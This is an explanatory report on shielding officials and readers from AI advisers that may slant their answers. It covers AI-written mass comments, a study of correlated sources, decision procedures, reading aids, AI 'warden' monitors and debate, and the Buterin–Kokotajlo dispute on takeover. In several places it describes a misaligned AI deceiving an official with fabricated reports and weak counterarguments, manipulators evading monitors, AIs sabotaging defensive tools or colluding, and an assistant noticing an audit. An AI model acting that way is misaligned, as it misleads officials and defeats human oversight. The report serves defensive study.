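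For a group like that, asking for conversations is better than monitoring them. An independent auditor could ask the aides to donate their chats about the bill, after deleting anything personal. If 15 of the 300 agreed and the slant was as thorough as in this example, the auditor would see it in their records. She should ask for chats from the past six months rather than the next six, because an assistant that remembers its users might learn from their messages that an auditor will be reading.

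## Protecting officials' decisions from AI advisers and briefing tools

A model's account of outside testing can reach the legislature through more than private chats. The chair of the committee handling the bill also gets letters from constituents, a summary of the public consultation, a memo from her staff and papers from outside experts. If the same model helped write most of these, she may mistake its repeated account for agreement among independent sources.

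### Where one model can stand behind several sources

Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress* lists some of the material a US congressional office handles, including mass emails from advocacy groups, letters from donors, constituents' tweets and dense policy papers. No legislator reads all of it, so staff condense it, and AI can help at every stage.

| What the chair sees | Where a model may come in | How her office could find out |
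|---|---|---|
| Constituents' letters | Drafting them, then sorting them | Phone a random sample of senders |
| Summary of public comments | Drafting comments, then grouping them into themes | Have a person read a random sample of the originals |
| Staff memo | Search, summary and first draft | Ask the aide for the prompts and the documents opened |
| Outside expert's paper | Literature search and drafting | Ask the expert the same questions |
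| Chatbot's answer | All of it | Note which company's model it was |

The consultation needs the closest scrutiny because the same model can help write the comments and then summarize them. Suppose only ten of 400 comments mention the faults that testers caught. A model that treats those faults as unimportant may have helped write many of the other 390, and may then leave the ten out of the summary as a minor theme.

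An aide would need a few hours to fill in the table for one decision. Some contributors won't answer honestly, and others won't know, because search engines and word processors now have AI built in. But if four of the five sources rely on one company's model, the chair at least knows where to look for a different opinion.

### What officials already use

Far more is publicly documented about which AI tools officials have than about how those tools affect their decisions. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He said leading models would soon be on all the department's networks, classified and unclassified. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* cites this announcement as a sign of rapid adoption. It also mentions that a candidate for the leadership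 of Canada's New Democratic Party, or the candidate's staff, used ChatGPT to answer the public's questions on Reddit. It says large fractions of staffers use AI to summarize bills and prepare for debates, but gives no figure.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman told critics that Kristersson didn't share sensitive information. That precaution addresses leaks, but a slanted answer to a question that contains no secrets can still influence an official's decisions.

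The UK government has developed its own set of AI tools, called Humphrey. One of them, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The Scottish Government tried it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures, and officials checked the results. The Guardian reported that Humphrey used language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government's own tool can therefore have the same blind spots as the chatbots that citizens used to write their responses.

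Existing rules mostly cover AI that makes or nearly makes a decision. A White House memo of April 2025 requires US agencies to take extra precautions when an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It doesn't apply to Congress. Under the UK's AI Playbook, from the same year, civil servants should keep meaningful human control over AI. Neither would offer much protection when an aide asks a chatbot why a hospital's diagnostic tool was late, because the AI only supplies background and a human still decides.

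US agencies have begun experimenting with AI in writing regulations, and former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that judges could overturn the resulting rules. That risk gives agencies a reason to record what the AI did.

### Twenty thousand emails and eighty-five letters

In June 2025 the air-quality agency for Southern California was about to vote on fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The rules would have affected about 10 million appliances. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5.

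The agency's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Two confirmed sending their messages, and three knew nothing about the messages sent in their names. CiviClick's chief executive said AI did not write the letters in this campaign and suggested that people might have forgotten sending them. He would not explain how the company generated the messages or found the senders, citing confidentiality agreements.

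Three denials out of five replies are worrying, but the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. With 100 replies, the margin of error would have been about 10 points either way. An agency that receives thousands of unexpected emails could call enough of the named senders to get that many replies before it votes.

The number of emails would have been weak evidence of public opinion even if every one had been genuine. CiviClick said it had approached more than half a million people. If 20,000 different people responded, they were less than 4% of those approached, and the board learned nothing about the views of the rest.

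It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, credited CiviClick with "the ultimate difference". But Klink said this in a sponsored interview with a trade publication, where he had reason to exaggerate. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions other pressures on the board. A US attorney had threatened a legal challenge, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Two changed votes would have reversed the decision, so even a modest influence could have been enough.

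A similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer messages. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent at least 85 of the letters opposing a rule to phase out gas water heaters. Staff at the local air district noted the opposition and recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron, a member of the council, gave the group about $150,000 in the quarter when the group was campaigning against the rule. The council didn't answer questions about what the money was for.

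Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't written the letters sent in their names. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that the council denied using AI. It is therefore uncertain whether either campaign used AI to write its letters. The campaigns are better evidence that agencies pay attention to the number of letters, and that the number needn't be large.

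California responded with Senate Bill 1159. Existing laws generally give a "person" the right to comment, request records and appear at hearings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The new law forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. It also frees agencies from having to treat messages from bots as if people had sent them. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists the bill as signed into law by the end of September.

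The law still lets people use a chatbot to improve their own letters, provided they write no more often than an ordinary person would. That exception seems right, but with it, a law like this would cover the testing campaign's invented engineer and not the clinic manager who signs an assistant's drafts. CiviClick itself supports the law and says it already complies.

A clerk can reduce the influence of mass comments by counting the separate pieces of evidence in them instead of the comments themselves. If 400 comments complain of delays but all refer to the same three products, the clerk counts three delays. This method gives no weight to honest citizens who write only "I support this bill," so the committee should measure support with a random poll and use the comments to learn facts it didn't know.

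### The letters that legislators answered

Officials had trouble recognizing machine-written mail before ChatGPT. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write advocacy letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. They used these letters to train GPT-3, an early language model, to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, alternating between human and machine letters, and treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible.

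Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of human-written emails and 15.4% of AI-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). With so many emails, the gap is probably too large to be chance, which suggests that some offices noticed a difference. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by Kreps and Kriner, who ran the experiment, reports almost identical reply rates for the two kinds of email on gun control and health policy. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights, the reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower for AI-written emails.

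Some of the letters written by GPT-3 contained obvious mistakes. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, and a puzzled legislator asked whether that was really her name. Kreps and Kriner advised offices to look for such mistakes and for a lack of local detail. That was sensible advice about GPT-3, but today's models make far fewer of these mistakes. Kreps and Kriner also suggested relying more on district polls and town meetings and less on the volume of mail, and that advice has lasted better.

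Mass campaigns used to be recognizable by their repeated text, but a model can easily write a different letter each time. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total.

The experiment measured replies, and legislators can reply politely without committing to anything. It therefore shows that machine-written letters can pass as constituents' mail, but not that they change votes.

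### The adviser that is usually right

An AI adviser may have more influence on an official than any single letter, because it may be the tool that summarizes all the letters. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that officials will believe a misaligned adviser because its past advice has served them well.

In the essay's example, an AI tells a politician that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. She once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent lately. An AI-fabricated think tank report finds that his foreign policy advice was consistently poor. Angry emails, some real and some synthetic, arrive about an issue he had told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence against its claim, it gives her the weakest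 counterarguments available.

The essay considers claims that are surprising but possible, like many others on which the AI has turned out to be right. It doesn't suggest that an AI could make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3. It deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that the AI is trying hard to deceive, that training hasn't fixed this, and that different models may cooperate.

A good record on other subjects is poor protection against an AI adviser that slants its answers on only one. Suppose an aide has checked 300 of an assistant's answers and found no mistakes. She can be fairly confident that its overall error rate is below 1%. But if only one in 200 of her questions concerns AI regulation, an assistant that slanted every answer on that subject and no others would have an overall error rate of 0.5%. She should test it on the subject where it might have something to gain, and look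 for omissions as well as errors.

One reply to the essay is that governments adopt technology slowly. The Pentagon's plans make this less reassuring than it once was, although officials may not rely on the tools it installs. Slow adoption probably leaves some time to prepare, though less each year.

Officials also have their own reasons to resist. A legislator whose voters want outside testing would lose support by opposing it, whatever her assistant advised. The essay replies that a capable AI can present its advice as good for her re-election, and that the benefit of trusting a good adviser doesn't depend on any single belief. It cites tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe, but they earned their living from cigarettes, so their case is better evidence for the power of incentives than for that of a trusted adviser. The legislators most at risk on the testing bill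 are those without strong interests on either side, and there may be many of them because the subject is technical.

The essay's reply about rival models is the most useful to a defender. If several AIs compete, one could expose another's deception. According to the essay, this might help, but only if the rival's goals lead it to speak up and someone has put it where it can see the problem. A model that only drafts speeches, for example, will never see the briefing. Even a clear objection may achieve little, because an official who sees two AIs disagree may side with her favorite or dismiss the dispute as a glitch. Still, a government can choose where to place a second model and decide in advance how to handle disagreements between the two, whereas it has much less control over its officials' incentives.

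It is harder to answer the essay's point that officials who check everything will be slower than colleagues who trust their AI, and may lose arguments and elections to them. Any safeguard must therefore take little time or apply to only a few decisions.

### How officials respond to machine advice

Experiments give some grounds for thinking that officials don't simply defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. However, the study took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for welfare fraud, so its participants had unusual reason to be wary. Treating an AI like a human expert can also be dangerous,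 because officials often have good reasons to trust human experts that may not apply to the AI.

In a study of security decisions, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were prone to rely on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, but many officials now know a little about AI and may be prone to the same overreliance.

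Neither experiment covers the essay's case, because no participant had worked with the adviser for months and seen its advice prove right. Both also tested single pieces of advice, whereas the committee chair gets the same advice from several sources.

### Five advisers, or one and a half

Suppose the chair wants to know how often outside tests find a serious fault that the developer missed. Each of her five sources gives an estimate that is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the average would typically be wrong by about 4.5 points.

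They cancel much less if the sources tend to be wrong in the same direction. Let σ be the typical error, n the number of advisers and ρ the correlation between any two advisers' errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. The variance (squared typical error) of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent advisers has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent advisers the group is worth:

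m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five advisers whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent advisers, because 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5. The average of the chair's five estimates is typically wrong by 8.2 points, only slightly better than one estimate alone.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 advisers | Worth of 20 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
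| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding more advisers from the same correlated group hardly helps. Five more would raise the chair's total from 1.47 to 1.56. One equally good adviser whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise it to about 2.5, provided the chair gave that adviser's view enough weight. If she weighted all six equally, the total would be only 2.0, because the five similar advisers would outweigh the different one.

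The 0.6 is an assumption, and a real office would have to estimate the correlation from many questions whose answers are now known. If two advisers' errors correlated at 0.6 over 30 old questions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If the campaign has led all five sources to understate the faults by 15 points, averaging their answers won't reduce that error, and their close agreement will make the result look more certain.

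### A procedure for decisions that matter

A legislature can't investigate the sources of every memo, so the steps below are for decisions that would be hard to reverse or in which AI systems or their developers have a stake. The testing bill is the second kind. The time estimates are rough guesses.

1. Before consulting any AI, the chair writes down how she would vote, how sure she is and what evidence would change her mind. This takes about twenty minutes. It doesn't stop an AI from influencing her, as the experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest, but she can compare her later view with the note and ask which fact made the difference. The step fails if her first view already came from the campaign's newsletter, and it backfires if pride in what she wrote makes her ignore good evidence.

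2. She or a qualified aide reads the most important sources in full. For the hospital story these are the test report and the record of the contract dispute. This could take a day or two, and it is wasted if an AI chose which documents counted as important. The office should ask both supporters and opponents of the bill what to read. If the test report is confidential, the committee may need to use its legal powers to get it.

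3. A researcher who hasn't seen the AI's briefing prepares a separate one without using AI. A week's work is a high price, and the result may cover less ground than the AI's. Its value lies in having different errors, which the researcher loses by relying on the same articles the model read. Phoning two testers and the hospital's purchasing manager would do more for the brief than another day of searching the web. The step also fails if the researcher quietly uses a chatbot to meet the deadline.

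4. Staff ask at least two other companies' models for the strongest case against the briefing's conclusion. Kristersson described asking chatbots much the same thing, whether his government should think the complete opposite. It takes only minutes, but models with the same blind spot will leave out the same fact, and a misaligned one could offer a deliberately feeble case. Staff should therefore show the answers to a real supporter of outside testing and ask what is missing. If two models disagree about a fact, someone should look it up instead of choosing between them.

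5. The office saves every prompt and answer, with a list of the documents the model opened, in storage that no AI can edit. When more of the record becomes public, a reviewer notes what the answers omitted. Such records can be useful to outsiders too. In 2025 New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The storage is cheap. The larger cost is in candor, because officials who expect to see their questions in print may turn to their personal phones, and then the log misses the conversations that matter most.

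6. Each office's assistant keeps its own memory. With a common memory, an assistant that learned of one legislator's doubts could use them in advising her colleagues. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* recommends avoiding large shared memories across government for a similar reason, though it warns that copies of an AI might coordinate through shared documents instead. Offices lose some convenience, since each has to explain the same background to its assistant. Separate memories also do nothing about a slant in the model itself, which every office would get.

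7. If the earlier steps reveal a serious conflict, the chair can postpone the vote. This is the riskiest step, because delay may be what the campaign wants. In the Bay Area, the council that had fought the water-heater rule claimed victory when staff recommended waiting a year. A postponement should therefore last weeks, and the committee should fix the new date and name the question it needs to settle at the same time.

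The whole procedure might take two weeks of staff time, spread over several people, which is feasible for a handful of bills a year. A military commander with an hour to decide can't commission a human brief, so the second model, the logs and the separate memories have to be in place beforehand.

These precautions are plausible, but a legislature should test them together before depending on them. Researchers could recruit about 190 legislative aides as volunteers for a study of AI briefings. Each aide would write a recommendation on an old product-safety dispute, using an AI briefing that leaves out a serious fault. A random half would also follow the first four steps. A study of this size would usually detect a difference if 30% of recommendations mentioned the fault without the steps and 50% did with them. Half of each group should get a tight deadline, to show how many aides skip the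 slow steps under time pressure.

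## Using AI reading aids and personal assistants as a defense

A reader of the retired engineer's newsletter has perhaps five minutes to check an article, while a committee chair can spend two weeks of staff time on the testing bill. Software could do some of the checking for the reader by looking up the test report, pointing out what the article omits, or warning him that a chatbot is steering him. In small experiments, such tools have helped people a good deal. They are much less certain to help against a misaligned AI, because that depends on who builds them and when.

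### Five designs

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five tools that could catch what fact-checks miss. The last column of the table applies each tool to the campaign on the testing bill.

| Tool | Input | Processing | Output | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on any web page | The page and its likely readers | AI drafts a note, and a classifier predicts whether most readers would find it helpful | A card beside the claim | Shows a note that readers like but that omits the same fact |
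| Rhetoric highlighting | An article and the works it cites | Finds stated and implied claims, retrieves background, ranks the problems | Underlined sentences with short explanations | Flags heated language and passes calm omissions |
| Reliability tracking | A person's past statements | Checks facts, predictions and promises against what happened | A track record by topic | Gives the engineer an excellent score |
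| Provenance tracing | A claim | Follows citations back to the original evidence and looks for circular ones | A tree of sources | Adds up small errors over a long chain |
| "Epistemic virtue" tests | An AI model | Swaps the company or opinion in otherwise identical questions | A public ranking of models | Misses a model that recognizes the test |

The notes would extend the AI-written notes on X to the rest of the web, including op-eds and newsletters. They would also share the weakness of a system that selects for approval.

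Reliability tracking could help the campaign. Nearly everything the engineer has published is true, so a tracker that scores only the accuracy of people's statements would rank him above an honest supporter of the bill who once got a date wrong. Provenance tracing works much better here. If forty submissions to the consultation all lead back to one hospital, the provenance tree shows that they amount to one piece of evidence, even if nobody finds out who coordinated them.

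Cost limits how much a reader can check. Forethought estimates that highlighting an hour's reading, about 600 sentences, might take 3 million tokens and cost anywhere from $1 to hundreds of dollars at 2025 prices. At $1 to $100 per hour of reading, highlighting a one-page article would cost about 3 cents to $3. A newsletter's readers could easily split that cost, but they would need a central service, which would have a record of what everyone reads and could change everyone's highlights at once.

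### The hospital article under a highlighter

The engineer's newsletter article makes the same true claims about the hospital as his post on X. A highlighter built to Forethought's design would first list those claims and the conclusions readers might draw from them. It would then need a different document for each conclusion.

| What the reader concludes | What the highlighter must retrieve |
|---|---|
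| Testing caused the eleven-week delay | The record of the contract dispute, which took up half of it |
| Testing achieved nothing | The test report, with the faults that the developer then fixed |
| The developer's own test would have been enough | The developer's results, which missed those faults |
| Compulsory tests would mean delay for no benefit | Delays and faults for many products, with and without outside tests |

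Without the test, the tool would still have been more than five weeks late, and it would have reached patients with its faults. The article doesn't mention or hint at this, so for every claim of cause and effect, the software has to search for evidence of what would have happened otherwise. If it finds the documents, it could underline "eleven weeks late" and add the note "A contract dispute caused about half of this delay. The testers also found faults that the developer fixed."

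If nobody has published the documents, the highlighter should display "No public record shows how much of the delay was due to testing." Leaving the sentence unmarked would be worse, because readers may take the lack of a mark as approval, as they may with posts that have no note.

Existing detectors mostly analyze wording. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an open-source detector that uses word lists and simple rules to measure 55 features of a text. Anyone can inspect it, and it doesn't depend on a leading AI company. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes part of a browser plugin with more than 140,000 users. It highlights 23 persuasion techniques, but averages only 23.7 across them on a scale where 100 means it finds every case and raises no false alarms. Either detector would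 probably pass the engineer's calm prose but might heavily flag an angry letter from a patient harmed by a faulty tool.

False alarms can ruin even a much better highlighter. If six of the 600 sentences are misleading, and the software catches five of them but also flags 2% of the rest, the reader gets 17 flags an hour, 12 of them wrong. He will probably stop looking at them within days. With a stricter setting that wrongly flags only 0.2%, he might get three correct flags and one wrong one. He could tolerate that, but the setting will tend to miss subtle cases like the hospital story.

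### Tests of corrections and warnings

Research suggests that AI tools could help correct false beliefs when they have good evidence to offer. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the belief and rated it from 0 to 100, and most then talked with an AI that argued against it before rating it again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent one tailored message instead of chatting. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

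A reading aid can therefore be brief and open about its purpose. But there is extensive public evidence against popular conspiracy theories, while the only evidence against the hospital story may be one unpublished report. Without that report, the aid lacks the kind of evidence that changed people's minds about conspiracy theories.

A warning can reduce AI persuasion without giving people facts about the subject under discussion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that was trying to change their opinions. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may emphasize one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%, and participants' general trust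 in AI didn't fall significantly. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which labels on AI-written messages and warnings about slanted writing assistants had no effect. The wording may explain part of the difference, since a label that names an AI author doesn't mention motives or selective evidence. The setting may matter too, because people writing with an assistant don't feel they are in an argument. The new result hasn't been peer reviewed, and Orchinik and Rand measured opinions only right after the chat. They also didn't test whether the warning makes people resist accurate AI answers as much as slanted ones.

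If the effect held up, a warning inside an AI assistant might halve the campaign's influence through that channel. It would do little to protect the newsletter's readers, who think a retired engineer writes it.

### A second AI that watches the first

Other tools monitor a conversation as it happens. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser companion that warns users about five kinds of chatbot manipulation, including flattery and brand promotion. In an experiment with 150 people, participants followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without help and 53.7% when warnings appeared at the moment of manipulation. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning significantly reduced compliance.

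Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and the effective warnings didn't change that. People apparently became more careful without learning to recognize what the chatbot was doing. That is fine if the companion is honest, but a dishonest one could easily steer people who act on warnings they can't evaluate.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in which a second model, the warden, reads the conversation and sends the user private advice. The 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. An AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden also made people warier of honest AI advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates'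 strengths and weaknesses for steering.

The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched. In simulations where AI models also played the users, the manipulator succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. The weak warden therefore provided almost nine-tenths of the protection that the stronger one did. But the manipulator was an ordinary model following instructions, and nobody had trained it to get past a warden. The human participants had also received the facts they needed, such as both candidates' profiles, so the human experiment shows little about finding a fact missing from the conversation.

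Readers who rely on such help for eighteen months may become worse at judging news without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real. Talking to an AI raised their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without the AI had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small, and the news items may have varied in difficulty, but it suggests that a reader who has used an aid for a year could be worse off than before if the aid failed or someone tampered with it.

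### Two AIs arguing in front of a reader

An assistant could instead show the reader a debate between two AIs, one on each side. Researchers have studied this kind of debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. They usually compare it with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Half of them were skeptical of mainstream views on the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. By design, about half of its participants started with a mistaken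 general belief.

| Share of correct judgments | Before and after one adviser | Before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in both studies, though 57.6% isn't far above chance. The single adviser's failures are just as relevant to testing. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, they ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. A biased assistant is in that adviser's position when it is the only one someone consults.

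Letting another AI decide the verdict is riskier than leaving it to the reader. In Carro and colleagues' tests, watching a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussing the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different AI judges, but didn't improve it in panels of seven copies of one model. In the single-model panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

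A full debate may also be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that on code and logic problems, one independent critique gave most of the benefit. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

For the hospital article, the reader first has to ask a question with two sides, such as "Did outside testing take eleven weeks and achieve nothing?" If the reader asks only "Is this article accurate?", the critic has no specific claim to dispute. Both of these experiments with people used the same model on both sides of the debate. If that model habitually treats the faults the testers found as a detail, neither side will bring them up. The critic should therefore be another company's model and should receive the documents separately.

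### The July 2025 dispute

Buterin and Kokotajlo debated whether such defenses could stop a very capable misaligned AI. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI wins the trust of its developer and the US government and, in the worse of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argued that takeover by persuasion was "far from a slam-dunk". He wanted individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that a persuader would face a person assisted by an analyzer only slightly less intelligent than itself. His early example was Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone for rumors and suspicious links. He conceded that equipping everybody in time would be very difficult, but thought that equipping politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough.

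Kokotajlo replied, in comments on his repost *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), that in his scenario nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal analyzer to hand out. The leading company's rivals have merged with it, gone out of business or built misaligned systems of their own. The alignment researcher Abram Demski added that the defensive tools would come from AI. If the best systems were all misaligned and working together, they could fail to produce any tool that threatened their plans, or produce a poor one.

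Researcher Tom Davidson answered that this sabotage might be detectable. A company's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and have human experts draw up their own list. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence against the AI, and the staff could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo thought people would argue endlessly over whether a missing or mediocre project was sabotage or just reflected different priorities. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that a company whose whole staff wanted these defenses would have real leverage. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had been imagining leaders who already trusted their AI. Davidson doubted that a company would make the effort.

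They also disagreed about how much competing developers would help. Davidson thought defenders six months behind could cope, since a takeover would take years of physical construction. He saw this as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project. Kokotajlo feared that six months was too long and would have felt better with several companies within three months of the leader. Finnveden warned that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity. Davidson replied that any one of them could do better by informing on the others.

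Four premises decide most of this.

Only the capability gap has some experimental evidence, and the warden results support Buterin's position. Some of the simulated wardens were 2024 models facing manipulators from 2026. That gap is sizable, but far smaller than the gap between watchers and an AI they cannot understand at all.

Demski's objection is strongest on independent training. He pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Carro and colleagues' mixed panels suggest that different companies' models make usefully different mistakes today, but the judges on those panels had no shared goals to protect.

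Eli Lifland, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, argued that being able to tell whether an AI is aligned may matter more than being able to build an aligned one. A buyer who could tell would need only one honest analyzer, from any source. The audits of private chatbots showed that outsiders who can only talk to a model struggle to tell whether it is aligned.

Of the premises behind this defense, early deployment is the one people can do most about. A misaligned system can't sabotage a tool that was finished and locked before the system existed, but the tool will become more outdated each year and will still have to search a web filled with the campaign's material. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that defenses arrive early. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions fed by chatbots. Since then, researchers have tested prototypes like the warden,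 but mostly on a few hundred paid participants.

The testing bill is an easier case for Buterin's defense than *AI 2027*. The campaign takes place while several companies still sell competing models and people can choose which model checks another, so the defense has a fair chance of working. Kokotajlo's objections would become much stronger if one company pulled well ahead or if every reading aid ended up running on one company's model. The bill's outcome could affect how soon anyone noticed either change.

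### What to ask before buying or funding one

Both Forethought and Buterin suggest starting with people whose decisions affect many others, such as legislative staff and journalists. A funder or a parliament choosing an aid for them should ask these questions.

- Who trained the underlying model? It should come from a different company than the assistant or briefing tool it checks. The seller should also show that the two models miss different facts when tested on old controversies.

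- Who can update it? Running it on the reader's own device protects privacy, but a bad update can still corrupt it. An independent body should rerun a fixed set of test articles before each update, and readers should be able to keep the old version.

- How does it perform against a stronger persuader? Testers could have a more capable model write 100 accurate but misleading articles, then let it see the aid's flags and revise each article ten times. If the aid catches 70 of the first drafts but only 25 of the last, the buyer should plan on 25, because a patient campaign has time to revise. The articles should stay inside the test.

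- How often does it flag fair articles? The seller should report this separately for writers on each side of the bill. An aid that flags 2% of opponents' sentences and 6% of supporters' would be helping the campaign.

- What happens when it disagrees with another tool? It should show both answers and link to the document that would settle the matter. A majority vote is a poor substitute if most of the tools run on one company's model.

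- Do readers open those links? If they rarely do, the aid has only changed whom they trust.

- Does it disclose how it tries to influence them? *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested AI advisers that used deceptive styles and warns that people who discover such manipulation may lose trust in AI information tools generally. An aid that exaggerates its warnings for the reader's own good runs the same risk.

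- How well do readers judge articles without it after six months? The seller should test this against a group that never had the aid. If the users do worse, the aid should sometimes ask for their own judgment before it shows its flags.
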